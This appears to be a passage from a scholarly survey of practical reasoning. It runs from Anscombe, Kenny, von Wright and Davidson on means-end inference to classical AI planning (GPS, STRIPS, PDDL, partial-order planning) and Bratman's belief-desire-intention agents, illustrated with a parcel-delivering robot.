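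An intention can affect what an agent should do next, even though it cannot make a bad end worth pursuing. The view that reasons for the means come only from reasons for the end, and not from the ruler's intention, deals with the murder case. But White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, points out that it fails when an agent has several acceptable options. Suppose a woman has equally good reasons to spend a week in Lisbon or in Oslo, and decides on Lisbon. Her reasons for going to Oslo are as good as before, but because she intends to go to Lisbon, it would be odd for her to book the flight to Oslo.

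It is also not obvious that there is always a reason to be coherent. Way has suggested that intending an end without intending the means wastes attention and effort, and Michael Bratman has suggested that incoherence is a failure to govern oneself. Others try to derive the norm from requirements on belief, arguing that intending to do something involves a belief about doing it. Joseph Raz treats coherence as a sign that a person's rational capacities are working properly, which does not imply that there is a reason to be coherent on every occasion. The encyclopedia describes a woman who intends to kill her boss, knows that she ought to give up the intention, and instead comes to intend the necessary means, poisoning the office coffee. This makes her more coherent. For Raz, if she could not give up the end, her reasoning working properly would have no value on that occasion.

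## The search for a logic of practical inference, 1957 to 1974

Carroll's regress suggests that taking the means to one's ends works as a rule of inference. Logicians have written down the rules of deduction, and between the late 1950s and the mid-1970s philosophers looked for the rules of practical inference too. Yet in *Intention* (1957), which prompted much of the search, Anscombe denied that practical reasoning is a kind of proof.

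### Anscombe on reasoning without proof

Anscombe held that the premises of practical reasoning, unlike those of ordinary reasoning, serve to show the point of an action. She complained that philosophers treated practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning that happens to end in "I ought to do such-and-such", which would make it differ from reasoning in biology only in its subject matter.

In her best-known example, a man considers that Vitamin X is good for all men over 60, that pigs' tripes are full of it, that he is a man over 60, and that here are some pigs' tripes. He says "So I'll have some" and takes some. The premises entail only that the food in front of him is of a kind that is good for him, not that he will have some. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, points out that he might be a vegetarian or already full, or that the tripes might be meant for someone else.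 Any of these could make it wrong to conclude "I'll have some", even though all four premises would still be true.

The man's inference is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable as it stands but may have to be withdrawn when a premise is added. A valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, it follows that Socrates is mortal, whatever else anyone learns about him. Logicians later built formal systems for defeasible inferences. Making the first premise stricter does not help. Anscombe considered "do everything conducive to not having a car crash" and observed that a driver could avoid a crash by abandoning the car in a gateway on the left or in one on the right, but could not do both.

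Anscombe also denied that wanting something is a premise. A farmer may reason, "They have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, so I'll go there." She called it "formally misconceived" to add "I want a Jersey cow" as the first premise. The farmer's end has to be specified, because someone who hoped to ruin the farm might avoid the market on the same grounds. But the end determines what to do with the facts and is not itself one of them. In a later example of hers, a woman sees a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. Her desire to kill them is one of the facts she reasons from, but her end is to be rid of the trouble.

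Anscombe thought Aristotle's account described an order found in intentional actions themselves. She said it would be "quite absurd" as a description of actual mental processes, and she did not think people usually run through such premises in their heads. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps to fill a house's tank with poisoned water, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. If someone keeps asking him "Why are you doing that?", his answers lead from the arm movement to the poisoning. Reasoning from the end to the means follows the same steps in reverse.

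The agent has to see each step as a way of bringing about the next. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, recalls Anscombe's case of someone who goes upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the basement. Getting the camera makes no sense as an answer to "Why?" in this case. The chain also ends where the agent no longer sees how to bring about the next step. The people in the house are members of the government, and the man hopes that their deaths will lead to a utopia, but he has no idea how. He is therefore poisoning a government but not bringing about a utopia.

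If the premises about Vitamin X prove nothing, the man may not be making an inference at all. Joseph Raz holds that in any valid argument, someone who relies on the premises and refuses to accept the conclusion is at fault in some way. But a man who accepts all the premises about Vitamin X is not at fault if he leaves the tripes on the plate, perhaps because he took a vitamin pill at breakfast.

### Kenny's mirror image of deduction

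The English philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a solution in 1966. The rules of deduction ensure that nobody passes from a truth to a falsehood. Kenny wanted rules to ensure that nobody passes from a plan that would satisfy their desires to one that would not. He called the property these rules preserve "satisfactoriness". He called goals and plans "fiats", because they express how things are to be rather than how things are, as propositions do. If *p* is the proposition that the door is open, *p*! is the fiat that the door is to be open.

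In Kenny's logic, an agent with goal *G*! and certain beliefs may infer plan *B*! whenever *G* follows from *B* together with those beliefs. This reverses the direction of ordinary inference, which goes from *B* to *G*. For example, "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person whose goal is to hug someone may settle on hugging Fred.

The parcel robot could use the rule at the door of Room 12:

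1. Its goal is *D*!, that the door is to be open.
2. It believes that if it turns the key (*T*), the door will be open (*D*).
3. By ordinary deduction, *D* follows from *T* and this belief.
4. It may therefore infer *T*!, that it is to turn the key.

In theoretical reasoning, inferring *T* from *D* would be a fallacy. A visitor who finds the door open cannot conclude that the robot turned the key, because a cleaner may have left it open. The same inference is sensible in practical reasoning, and Kenny's rule explains why. The rule also answers Raz's worry, at least in part. If breaking down the door would also work, the rule permits either plan and requires neither. Similarly, the man who leaves the tripes declines an inference that the rule permits but does not require.

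The rule permits too much. "Open the door and smash the window" entails "open the door", so a robot with the goal of opening the door may infer that it is to open the door and smash the window. The rule would equally let it add any other act. A contradiction entails everything, so whatever the goal is, the rule even permits a plan to both turn the key and not turn it.

Kenny knew about the extra acts. He replied that if something is wrong with smashing the window, the agent should have a second goal of keeping the window unsmashed. A satisfactory plan must then secure both an open door and an unsmashed window, and "open the door and smash the window" does not. Adding the second goal therefore cancels a conclusion the robot had already drawn.

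Kenny's logic gives a precise account of one way in which practical inference is defeasible. An extra premise gives the reasoner more to work with in a deduction, but an extra goal can defeat a practical inference because the plan must satisfy that goal too. Extra beliefs cannot defeat an inference in this logic, since a goal that follows from the plan and the agent's beliefs still follows when the agent adds another belief. Learning that tripes are high in cholesterol would not by itself defeat the man's inference. He would also need a goal about his cholesterol, and if he had one all along, the rule should not have let him infer the plan in the first place.

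The second goal also creates a difficulty for harmless plans. "The robot turns the key" and "turning the key opens the door" do not entail that the window stays intact, so turning the key is no longer satisfactory unless the robot also believes that turning keys does not smash windows. It would need a similar belief for everything else it wants to leave undisturbed.

Anscombe objected to the extra acts even when nobody minds the damage, because they don't help achieve the goal. Smashing the window does nothing to open the door. A goal often does take two acts, as when the robot turns the handle and pushes. But Kenny's rule doesn't distinguish the push from the smashing of the window, because it requires only that the whole plan satisfy the goal, not that each act contribute to it.

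She also thought it comical that the rule left out steps that are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the door will open only if the robot fetches the key, but fetching it does not guarantee that the door will open. Under the rule, the robot cannot infer that it is to fetch the key. Kenny defended this result by arguing that a plan consisting only of a necessary step will not achieve the goal. To accommodate both points, Small suggests that an agent may infer a necessary step only along with the other steps that complete a sufficient plan. This seems right, since nobody can drive to work without starting the engine, but there is no point in starting it if the garage door is stuck.

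### Von Wright and the agent who does not act

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made necessary means the central case. In his example from 1963, a man wants to make a hut habitable, it will not become habitable unless he heats it, and so he must heat it. Logicians were still working on this inference in *Practical Inference* (2018). By 1971, in his book *Explanation and Understanding*, von Wright had developed it into a schema about what an agent does:

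1. The agent intends to bring about *E*.
2. He thinks that he cannot bring about *E* unless he does *M*.
3. Therefore he sets about doing *M*, unless he forgets about the time or something prevents him.

In the full version, the agent intends to bring about *E* by a certain time, and sets about *M* no later than when he thinks it is time to. Someone who starts late because his watch is slow is therefore not a counterexample.

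Von Wright wanted the schema to do for history and the social sciences what explanation by natural laws does for physics, not to describe how people deliberate. An observer who knows a man's intention and beliefs can use it to predict that he will heat the hut. The schema also works in the other direction, so an observer who sees him carrying logs through the door can use it to explain what he is doing.

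Von Wright's account does not easily fit an agent who has several sufficient means. If a stove and an oil heater would both warm the hut and a man lights the stove, his intention to warm the hut and his beliefs about the means do not explain why he chose the stove. Von Wright answered that either the man had a further aim that made the stove necessary, such as spending as little as possible, or the explanation remains incomplete. But Small doubts that there is always such an aim. A person can choose the stove because it is more pleasant without aiming to heat the hut as pleasantly as possible, and can also choose it for no reason at all.

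The connection between the first two lines of the schema and the third is harder to explain. If it is logical, an agent cannot satisfy the first two lines and fail to act when nothing stops him, just as a bachelor cannot be married. If it is causal, his intention and belief produce the action, but they could conceivably fail to. Von Wright favoured a logical connection because he thought that a cause and its effect must be identifiable separately, and that intentions and actions are not. An observer has to look at what the man does to find out whether he intends to heat the hut, but cannot tell that he is heating the hut, and not just moving logs, without knowing what he intends.

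This argument does not prove as much as von Wright needed. Davidson had already observed in 1963 that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is logically true, even though the fire did have a cause. One event can therefore cause another even when their descriptions are logically connected.

The exceptions in the third line also count against a logical connection. A man who intends to heat the hut by evening may break his leg at noon or lose track of the time while reading. These accidents matter because they interrupt a process that has to continue until he lights the stove, not because they change what the premises entail. Von Wright himself gave a harder case, in which a man who has resolved to kill a tyrant stands before him with a loaded revolver but does not fire. Doctors find no sign of paralysis, and the man denies that he has changed his mind. One can always insist that he must have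 changed it, but then the schema is true only because no failure to act is allowed to count against it. Von Wright accepted that if such a case is imaginable, the action does not follow with logical necessity.

Von Wright therefore limited his claim. In *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972), he argued that when the argument is logically conclusive, it is a schema for understanding behaviour. Once the man has fired, an observer who sees this as killing the tyrant to carry out his resolve can connect intention, belief and action without a gap. Before he fires, something can always go wrong. A connection that is conclusive only in hindsight cannot guarantee a prediction, so this is a large concession. Rex Martin went further in *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990), arguing that the schema is a causal principle and states a lawlike regularity.

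In 1973 Davidson described a difficult case for the causal view. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. Singh explains in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that Anscombe rejected causal accounts altogether. For her, a reason makes sense of an action from the agent's point of view, and what produced the movement is a separate matter. The climber's case shows that causation is not sufficient for acting for a reason, but it does not show that causation is unnecessary. The case of the man with the broken leg is easiest to understand if something has to carry an intention through to the action.

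### One set of truths, two uses

Anscombe wrote a reply to von Wright in 1974, which was not published until 1989. In it she withdrew both her claim that practical inference has a completely different form from theoretical inference and her criticism of Aristotle for treating the two as the same.

Her new example used two conditionals. If plants are fed with certain substances, they will grow spectacularly, and if the substances are in the soil, the plants will be fed with them. A botanist who finds the substances in the soil can predict spectacular growth. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can reason back to putting them in the soil. Both rely on the same conditionals but put them to a different "service", as Anscombe called it. On this view, Kenny's logic is ordinary logic used in the other direction, and in 1989 he agreed that the same logical truths serve both kinds of reasoning.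 Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, likewise holds that the deductive part of practical reasoning needs no special principles.

Anscombe holds that a practical inference can be valid even when its end is bad, as when the man at the pump correctly works out how to poison people. A deduction can likewise be valid when its premises are false.

Her proposal removes the need for a second set of truths about what follows from what, but it is less clear that "use" can do everything Kenny wanted his rules to do. "If the robot opens the door and smashes the window, the door is open" is a logical truth, and so as good a conditional as any about plants. Anscombe had to exclude it because smashing the window is not a means of opening the door, and she conceded that this restriction apparently cannot be stated in purely formal terms. She also limited practical inference to future matters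 that our actions can affect. Without that limit, absurd results would follow, because logicians usually count a conditional as true whenever its second half is true. "If I steal a car, Hume died in 1776" is true on this reading, but nobody can bring about Hume's death by stealing a car.

Side effects raise the same problem. The robot cannot deliver the parcel without fetching the key, nor can it do so without wearing down its tyres. The two conditionals have the same form, but only fetching the key is a means. Anscombe can correctly say that practical reasoning is for finding means and that wearing down the tyres is not one, but this assumes that we already understand what a means is.

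Small would build that grasp into the premises by replacing the ordinary "if" with a special connective for "I can do this by doing that", which holds only if the agent can do it and knows how. Anton Ford's example of a bomb shows why this matters. Someone may know that snipping the wire between the detonator and the explosive would disarm the bomb, but be unable to tell which wire that is. The conditional is true, and any deduction from it is valid, but this person can't act on it until they can look at the bomb and think "this wire". Logic can show that snipping the right wire would work, but finding the wire takes perception and skill. Small's connective records whether the agent has these abilities, but doesn't provide them.

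## Means-ends analysis and planning programs, from 1957

Anscombe thought Aristotle's chain of premises would be an absurd description of what goes on in people's heads. In 1957, the year her *Intention* appeared, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that reasoned in much this way and that they intended as a description of human thinking. They had asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they built GPS to reproduce the students' steps as closely as they could. The first planning programs for robots borrowed its method.

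### The General Problem Solver

In July 1959 the magazine Computers and Automation printed the paper on GPS that the three had presented at a conference in Paris. The program works with objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic the objects are expressions and the operators are rules for rewriting them.

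GPS solves problems mainly by means-ends analysis. It finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then picks an operator that reduces it. The paper's everyday example is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. The car needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, but the shop's staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent has to telephone.

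The program has three types of goal, and a method for each:

- To transform object *a* into object *b*, GPS compares them and picks the most important difference. It sets up the goal of reducing that difference, which gives a new object *c*, and then the goal of transforming *c* into *b*.
- To reduce a difference, GPS consults a table that links each kind of difference to the operators that affect it. It then sets up the goal of applying one of those operators.
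- To apply an operator to *a*, GPS checks whether *a* has the form that the operator requires. If so, it produces the result. If not, it sets up the goal of transforming *a* into that form.

The third method can lead back to the first, so GPS may work on goals of the same type at many levels at once. To avoid looping, it evaluates each new goal and rejects unpromising ones. It also works on the hardest differences first, even if this creates easier ones. For the parcel robot, the locked door should rank above the robot's position. If the program dealt with position first, the robot would drive to Room 12 without the key, then have to drive to the office and back to get it.

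In one logic problem, GPS had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It found that R was at the wrong end and swapped the two halves. Next it detected an "if" where the target had an "or". The first rule listed in the table did not fit the expression, and making it fit would have required removing the same difference, so GPS rejected the goal of making it fit. A second rule gave "P or Q", and one more swap produced the target. GPS set up 16 goals in all to make the three rewritings.

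In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig write of Aristotle's account of deliberation that "Aristotle's algorithm was implemented 2300 years later" in GPS, which they say would now be called "a regression planning system". A regression planner searches backwards from the goal. *Regression Planning* describes this search as moving between subgoals, with actions connecting them.

The comparison is only partly right. The parent does reason as Aristotle describes, since telephoning is the last step he thinks of and the first he takes. GPS works this way whenever it cannot yet apply the operator it has chosen. But it begins by comparing the goal with what it already has, and once it can apply an operator, it does so and continues from the result. In the logic problem, it found the three rewritings in the order it made them. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program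 GPS-2-2*, traces a later version through the same problem. That version kept separate lists for expressions derived from the starting point and from the goal, and on this run it added nothing to the goal list.

GPS also has no counterpart to the doctor who finishes deliberating and starts treating the patient, because in logic, writing down the new expression completes the step.

### Deducing a command

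McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program that would deduce what to do and then do it. He called it the advice taker, because its users would improve its behaviour by telling it facts. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to be at the airport, and his car is at home too. Sixteen premises state where things are, where one can walk or drive, and what the man wants. The last one is:

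*x*, canachult(*x*, prog(*y*, *z*), *w*), want(*w*) → do(*y*)

In words, if *x* is the case, and doing *y* and then *z* can then bring about *w*, and *w* is wanted, then do *y*. This is a means-end inference written as a premise. The program was to deduce eight propositions from the sixteen premises, ending with do(go(desk, car, walking)), a command to walk to the car. McCarthy wrote that deducing this last proposition "initiates action".

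In the paper, the program runs in a cycle. A deduction routine draws conclusions from a list of premises, and the program carries out those that have the form of commands. One possible command is to run the deduction routine again. The deduction therefore ends in a sentence, and a separate mechanism acts on it, as Carroll's regress suggests it must.

At the conference where McCarthy presented the paper, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called it half-baked. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel argued that the command to walk could not possibly follow from the premises, since it might be cheaper to take a taxi, or the man might decide to cancel his flight. McCarthy replied that he intended the logic to be faultless, though he could not guarantee the premises. The conclusion was only the command to walk, and he did not suppose that anyone could "deduce one's way to the airport".

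McCarthy was right that the command follows, but it follows only because of his last premise, and Bar-Hillel's doubts are better directed at that premise. It makes every workable two-step way of getting something wanted a command. If the premises also stated that the man could call a taxi and ride in it, the program would deduce that he should do that as well. The same problem arises for Anscombe's driver, who has a gateway on either side.

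A decade later, Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, used deduction to find whole plans. In this system every fact names the state in which it holds, and an action is a function that takes one state and gives another. To find out how to get an object to place *d*, the user asks the program, QA3, to prove that there is a state in which the object is at *d*. The proof has to construct such a state, and in Green's example it is:

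push(object, *c*, *d*, push(object, *b*, *c*, *s*₁))

Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object from *b* to *c* and then from *c* to *d*, starting in state *s*₁. QA3 obtains the plan by carrying a placeholder for the answer through the proof. Each step may fill in more of the placeholder, and this proof filled in the last push first.

A proof that a goal is reachable does not always contain a usable plan. Green describes an action *i* that leads from *a* to either *b* or *c*, without specifying which. Action *j* leads from *b* to the goal, and action *k* leads there from *c*. The program can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer, "*i* then *j*, or *i* then *k*", does not specify which action to take after *i*. Green's remedy was to let plans include tests, so that the program could produce the plan "do *i*, and if you are at *b* do *j*, otherwise do *k*".

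The system also needed premises about everything that an action leaves unchanged. Without such a premise, it could not prove that a box is still in its place after the robot has driven across the room. Researchers call this the frame problem.

### STRIPS

Green's program was part of a Stanford Research Institute project to build a mobile robot, named Shakey because its television camera shook when it moved. Two of the project's researchers, Fikes and Nilsson, were frustrated by the frame problem and wrote STRIPS, published in 1971. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) write that its way of representing operators was arguably its main technical contribution.

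STRIPS describes a state as a set of logical formulas. It uses a theorem prover only for questions about a single state, such as whether the goal is true in it. Changes from one state to another take place outside the logic. Each operator has preconditions, which must be true before STRIPS can apply it, a delete list of formulas that stop being true, and an add list of formulas that become true:

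new state = (old state − delete list) + add list

Everything that neither list mentions stays as it was. Under this convention, the "STRIPS assumption", the programmer doesn't have to state that boxes stay put when the robot drives.

The parcel problem needs five operators, where *x* and *y* can be the dock, the drawer or the door of Room 12:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
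|---|---|---|---|
| Go from *x* to *y* | Robot at *x* | Robot at *x* | Robot at *y* |
| Take key | Robot at drawer, key in drawer | Key in drawer | Robot has key |
| Unlock | Robot at door, robot has key | Room locked | Room unlocked |
| Enter | Robot at door, room unlocked | Robot at door | Robot in room |
| Put parcel down | Robot in room, parcel on board | Parcel on board | Parcel in room |

A regression planner starts from the goal, "parcel in room". It looks for an operator that adds something it needs and deletes nothing it needs. It then works out what must be true beforehand:

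needed before = (needed after − add list) + preconditions

Only "put parcel down" adds "parcel in room", so the robot must first be in the room with the parcel on board. The planner repeats the calculation until all the remaining conditions are true in the initial state. The middle column below shows the results from top to bottom. The right-hand column shows the full state after each step and reads from bottom to top, because the robot starts with the bottom row.

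| Step (last step first) | Needed before the step | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Put parcel down | Robot in room, parcel on board | Robot in room, robot has key, room unlocked, parcel in room |
| Enter | Robot at door, room unlocked, parcel on board | Robot in room, robot has key, room unlocked, parcel on board |
| Unlock | Robot at door, robot has key, parcel on board | Robot at door, robot has key, room unlocked, parcel on board |
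| Go from drawer to door | Robot at drawer, robot has key, parcel on board | Robot at door, robot has key, room locked, parcel on board |
| Take key | Robot at drawer, key in drawer, parcel on board | Robot at drawer, robot has key, room locked, parcel on board |
| Go from dock to drawer | Robot at dock, key in drawer, parcel on board | Robot at drawer, key in drawer, room locked, parcel on board |

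The search can choose a step that requires an impossible state. Before unlocking, the robot must be at the door and have the key. If the planner chose "take key" as the step just before unlocking, the robot would have to be at the door and at the drawer at once. Ruml, in *Lecture 17, CS 730*, lists this as a general weakness of searching backwards, which considers only relevant states but includes some that can never arise. Searching forwards visits only states that the robot can reach, but many of them are irrelevant to the parcel.

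Fikes and Nilsson designed STRIPS to reason both backward from the goal and forward from the current state, as GPS did. STRIPS first tried to prove that the goal was already true in the current state. If the proof failed, the unfinished part served as the "difference", and STRIPS looked for operators whose add lists would help complete the proof. As soon as an operator's preconditions were true, STRIPS applied it and continued from the new state.

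STRIPS chooses operators by their add lists, which partly answers Anscombe's complaint about the smashed window in Kenny's logic. Smashing the window adds nothing that opening the door requires, so STRIPS would not select that action.

### Goals that interfere

Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that if a program looks only at add lists, it may choose an operator that supplies one thing but deletes another that the program was relying on. The Sussman anomaly, a small problem with toy blocks named after Gerald Sussman of MIT, shows how this can happen. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if the block has nothing on top of it.

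If the program starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts with "B on C", it can achieve this in one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and the program has to take B off C to reach it. Either way, it undoes the subgoal it has just achieved. The best plan is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. This plan begins work on one subgoal, completes the other, and then returns to the first. A program that always finishes one subgoal before starting the next can still reach the goal, but if it starts with "A on B", it takes five moves instead of three.

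Partial-order planning avoids the trap by leaving the order of steps open until there is a reason to fix it. For every precondition of every step, the planner records what makes it true, which may be an earlier step or the initial state. If some other step would make the precondition false too soon, the planner moves that step earlier or later. With the blocks, this works as follows:

1. The plan needs three steps: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.
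2. The arm can move B only while B is clear, as it is at the start. Putting A on B would end that, so B must move before A does.
3. The arm can move C only while C is clear, as it also is at the start. Putting B on C would end that, so C must move before B does.

Only one order is left, and it is the best plan.

The planner's records also show what each step is for. Fetching the key supplies a precondition of unlocking the door. Nothing in the plan depends on wearing down the tyres, so that counts as a side effect. This distinction relies on the add lists, in which a person has already specified which actions bring about which results, so it is not the purely formal distinction that Anscombe thought was missing.

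### A common language, and the cost of planning

In 1998 a committee led by Drew McDermott published the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, so that different planners could compete on the same problems. Researchers later set PDDL problems for language models too. One file describes the operators, and a second lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. An operator for unlocking rooms might look like this:

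```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?room ?key)
  :precondition (and (at-door ?room) (has ?key) (opens ?key ?room))
  :effect (and (unlocked ?room) (not (locked ?room))))
```

The question marks indicate variables, so one description covers every room and key, and "not" replaces the delete list. Kohlhase (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 1*, describes the ambition as writing one program that can solve all classical search problems. A program could also treat a problem as a black box that generates successor states and recognises the goal, but a PDDL description lets it examine the operators and work out which ones might help.

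One use of this is to estimate how far a state is from the goal. The planner solves a relaxed problem in which the operators have no delete lists, so every fact stays true once it has become true, and it uses the length of that solution as the estimate. The Sussman anomaly has three possible first moves. The relaxed problem takes two more steps after C goes to the table, and three after B goes onto C or C onto B. A planner that searches forwards and follows the lowest estimate therefore starts correctly, by moving C to the table. *Using Regression-Match Graphs to Control Search in Planning* (McDermott, 1999) describes a planner that also builds its plans from the first step onwards. It estimates the remaining work by reasoning back from the goal while ignoring interference between subgoals.

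Such estimates can mislead, and in the worst case planning takes a huge amount of computation. Thirty facts that can each be true or false allow more than a billion states. Plans can also be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or over a million for twenty discs. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that even deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

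Many practical problems are much easier than the worst case. The planners in the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook could produce plans of only dozens of steps, while those in the second edition reached tens of thousands. Even so, *Goal Regression* argues that an agent in a complex environment has to plan defeasibly, because it cannot in general run a search like this to its end.

### Planner and executor

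A planner proves that a series of steps leads to the goal if the initial state is as described and the operators work as described. The proof is therefore theoretical reasoning, like the robot's answer to the building manager.

The conditions also fail in practice. Green pointed out that Shakey pushed boxes without gripping them, across an uneven floor, so it could not predict exactly where they would end up. He proposed that the robot plan a push, carry it out, back up, look at the result and plan again if necessary. For STRIPS, Fikes and Nilsson built a separate program, the execution monitor, to supervise the robot as it carried out a plan.

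For each point in the plan, the monitor calculates only what must be true for the remaining steps to succeed, so the world need not match the planner's predictions in every detail. The middle column of the table above lists these requirements for the parcel problem. After each action, the monitor checks whether the goal is true. If it isn't, the monitor checks the requirements of the plan's final step, then those of the step before it, and so on, and carries out the first step it finds whose requirements are met. If a cleaner has unlocked Room 12 by the time the robot returns with the key, the monitor skips the unlocking and sends the robot in. If the key fails to turn, the monitor tries again. If the robot has dropped the key on the way, none of the requirements are met, and the monitor requests a new plan.

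Fikes and Nilsson made the monitor keep to the existing plan where it could, because they assumed that planning again would take a lot of computation. They admit that a new plan might be more efficient. Suppose the cleaner unlocks Room 12 while the robot is still on its dock. The requirements of the first step are still met, so the monitor sends the robot to the drawer for a key it no longer needs. A robot acting from habit would do the same, so leaving the room unlocked as a test would not distinguish it from this robot, even though a planner worked out every step this one takes.

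## Intentions in philosophy and in software, from 1987

The execution monitor for STRIPS kept to an existing plan because replanning took a lot of computation. In 1987 the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that people have intentions for much the same reason. Thinking takes time, so they settle some questions early and then stop reconsidering them. Programmers soon built this idea into software agents and ran simulations to find out when it helps.

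### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

Philosophers who explained actions by desires and beliefs naturally tried to explain intentions for the future in the same way. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, starts instead from what such intentions do for people. They let people think ahead, when it is convenient, about what to do when they will be busy, and coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

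In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. His plan is partial, since it doesn't yet include a way of getting from the hotel to the airport. Because he intends to fly, he has to find one, and it has to fit his other plans. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. He can still take a cab or a bus afterwards, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. His desires and beliefs settle which of the two he takes, but his earlier plans have already narrowed his options to these. He can put off the choice as long as he makes it in time to act on it.

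In another of Bratman's cases, a driver can reach San Francisco by Highway 101 or Highway 280, which are equally good. His desires and beliefs favour neither, but he decides on 280 long before the junction. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* points out that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options. The driver can now offer a lift to someone who lives along 280, though that road is no better than it was. His new belief that he will take 280, which a defender of the belief-desire model could cite, cannot replace the intention, because he is entitled to that belief only by having settled the matter.

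An intention also has to resist reconsideration. Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report", which we have no general reason to act on if our view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison overlooks that resistance. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. If he thought it over, he would reasonably choose the quartet. But thinking it over takes time and may upset other arrangements, and if these drawbacks outweigh the gain, it is reasonable for him to go to the theatre. If he learned that the theatre was closed, he would have to reconsider.

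A person can't work out each time whether reconsidering an intention is worthwhile, because that would use up the time they are trying to save. Bratman says that people rely on habits instead, and that not reconsidering is reasonable when the habit behind it is beneficial in the long run. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, suggest that sticking to a goal may also protect decisions from interference and keep people motivated when rewards are distant.

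### A robot that filters its options

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman and the computer scientists Israel and Pollack turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. They observed that planning programs searched for means but were usually designed as if the world would stay still during the search. Decision theory compared options but took the list of options as given. An agent needs to find means and compare options before the situation changes.

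Their design separates the recipes an agent knows from the plans it has adopted. The parcel robot could have a recipe for breaking down doors without planning to break one down. Suppose it has adopted a plan to deliver the parcel by noon. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete the plan, such as fetching the key or calling the caretaker. An opportunity analyser proposes options that serve no existing plan, such as using a charger that has just become free. A compatibility filter then removes options that clash with the adopted plans. It would reject a two-hour recharge at eleven because the robot would miss its noon deadline. Deliberation weighs the remaining options and produces new intentions.

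The filter saves time only if it is much quicker than deliberation, so it may have to be crude. If it compared only times and places, for example, it would let through some incompatible options and block some compatible ones. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets an incompatible option through if it meets a preset condition, such as saving a lot of money. The agent then weighs that option against the intention it conflicts with.

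Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a dead video display and takes a new picture tube along. They describe six things that could happen next:

| Rosie finds | Rosie's response | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, weighing the options costs more than it gains |
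| The old tube is repairable, but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changes nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | No, a quick comparison was worth making |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, other work matters more |

They call Rosie "cautious" in the first three cases and "bold" in the others. No design could get all six right. Rosie would have to know the outcome of deliberation beforehand to deliberate only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, and could then switch without deliberating. A designer can only make the override more or less sensitive, and reducing one kind of mistake makes the other more likely.

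### The belief-desire-intention loop

A survey, *BDI Agent Architectures*, traces thirty years of work on belief-desire-intention agents to Bratman's book and to early programs such as the Procedural Reasoning System. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) described a simplified version of that program and a system for managing arrivals at Sydney airport, then in trials. The airport illustrates why they wanted intentions as well as beliefs and desires. The wind can change while the system is working out a landing order or while the aircraft are following it. Recalculating after every change would take too long, but never revising the first answer would be risky. The program therefore has to store its current choice so that it can keep to it, reconsidering only occasionally.

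Programmers supply the agent with a library of plans. Each has a trigger, a precondition, and a body made up of actions and subgoals. For the parcel robot, the main loop would run like this:

1. **Observe.** A new event arrives: there is a parcel for Room 12.
2. **Generate options.** The program looks up the plans that this event triggers and whose preconditions hold. It finds two, delivering the parcel to the room and leaving it at reception.
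3. **Filter.** The program selects which options to adopt. Reception closes before the robot could get there, so it selects delivery to the room.
4. **Commit.** It adds this plan to its intentions.
5. **Execute.** If an intention calls for a basic action now, the robot performs that one action. Here the plan first needs Room 12 to be unlocked, which is a subgoal, so the program posts it as a new event.
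6. **Reconsider.** The program collects any further events and drops whatever it has achieved or now believes impossible. Then it starts again.

On the second pass, the subgoal triggers a plan to unlock the room with the key, and on the third, the need for a key triggers a plan to fetch it. The program keeps these plans in a stack, with fetching the key on top, unlocking the room below it, and delivering the parcel at the bottom. It works on the top plan, removes it when done, and continues with the next.

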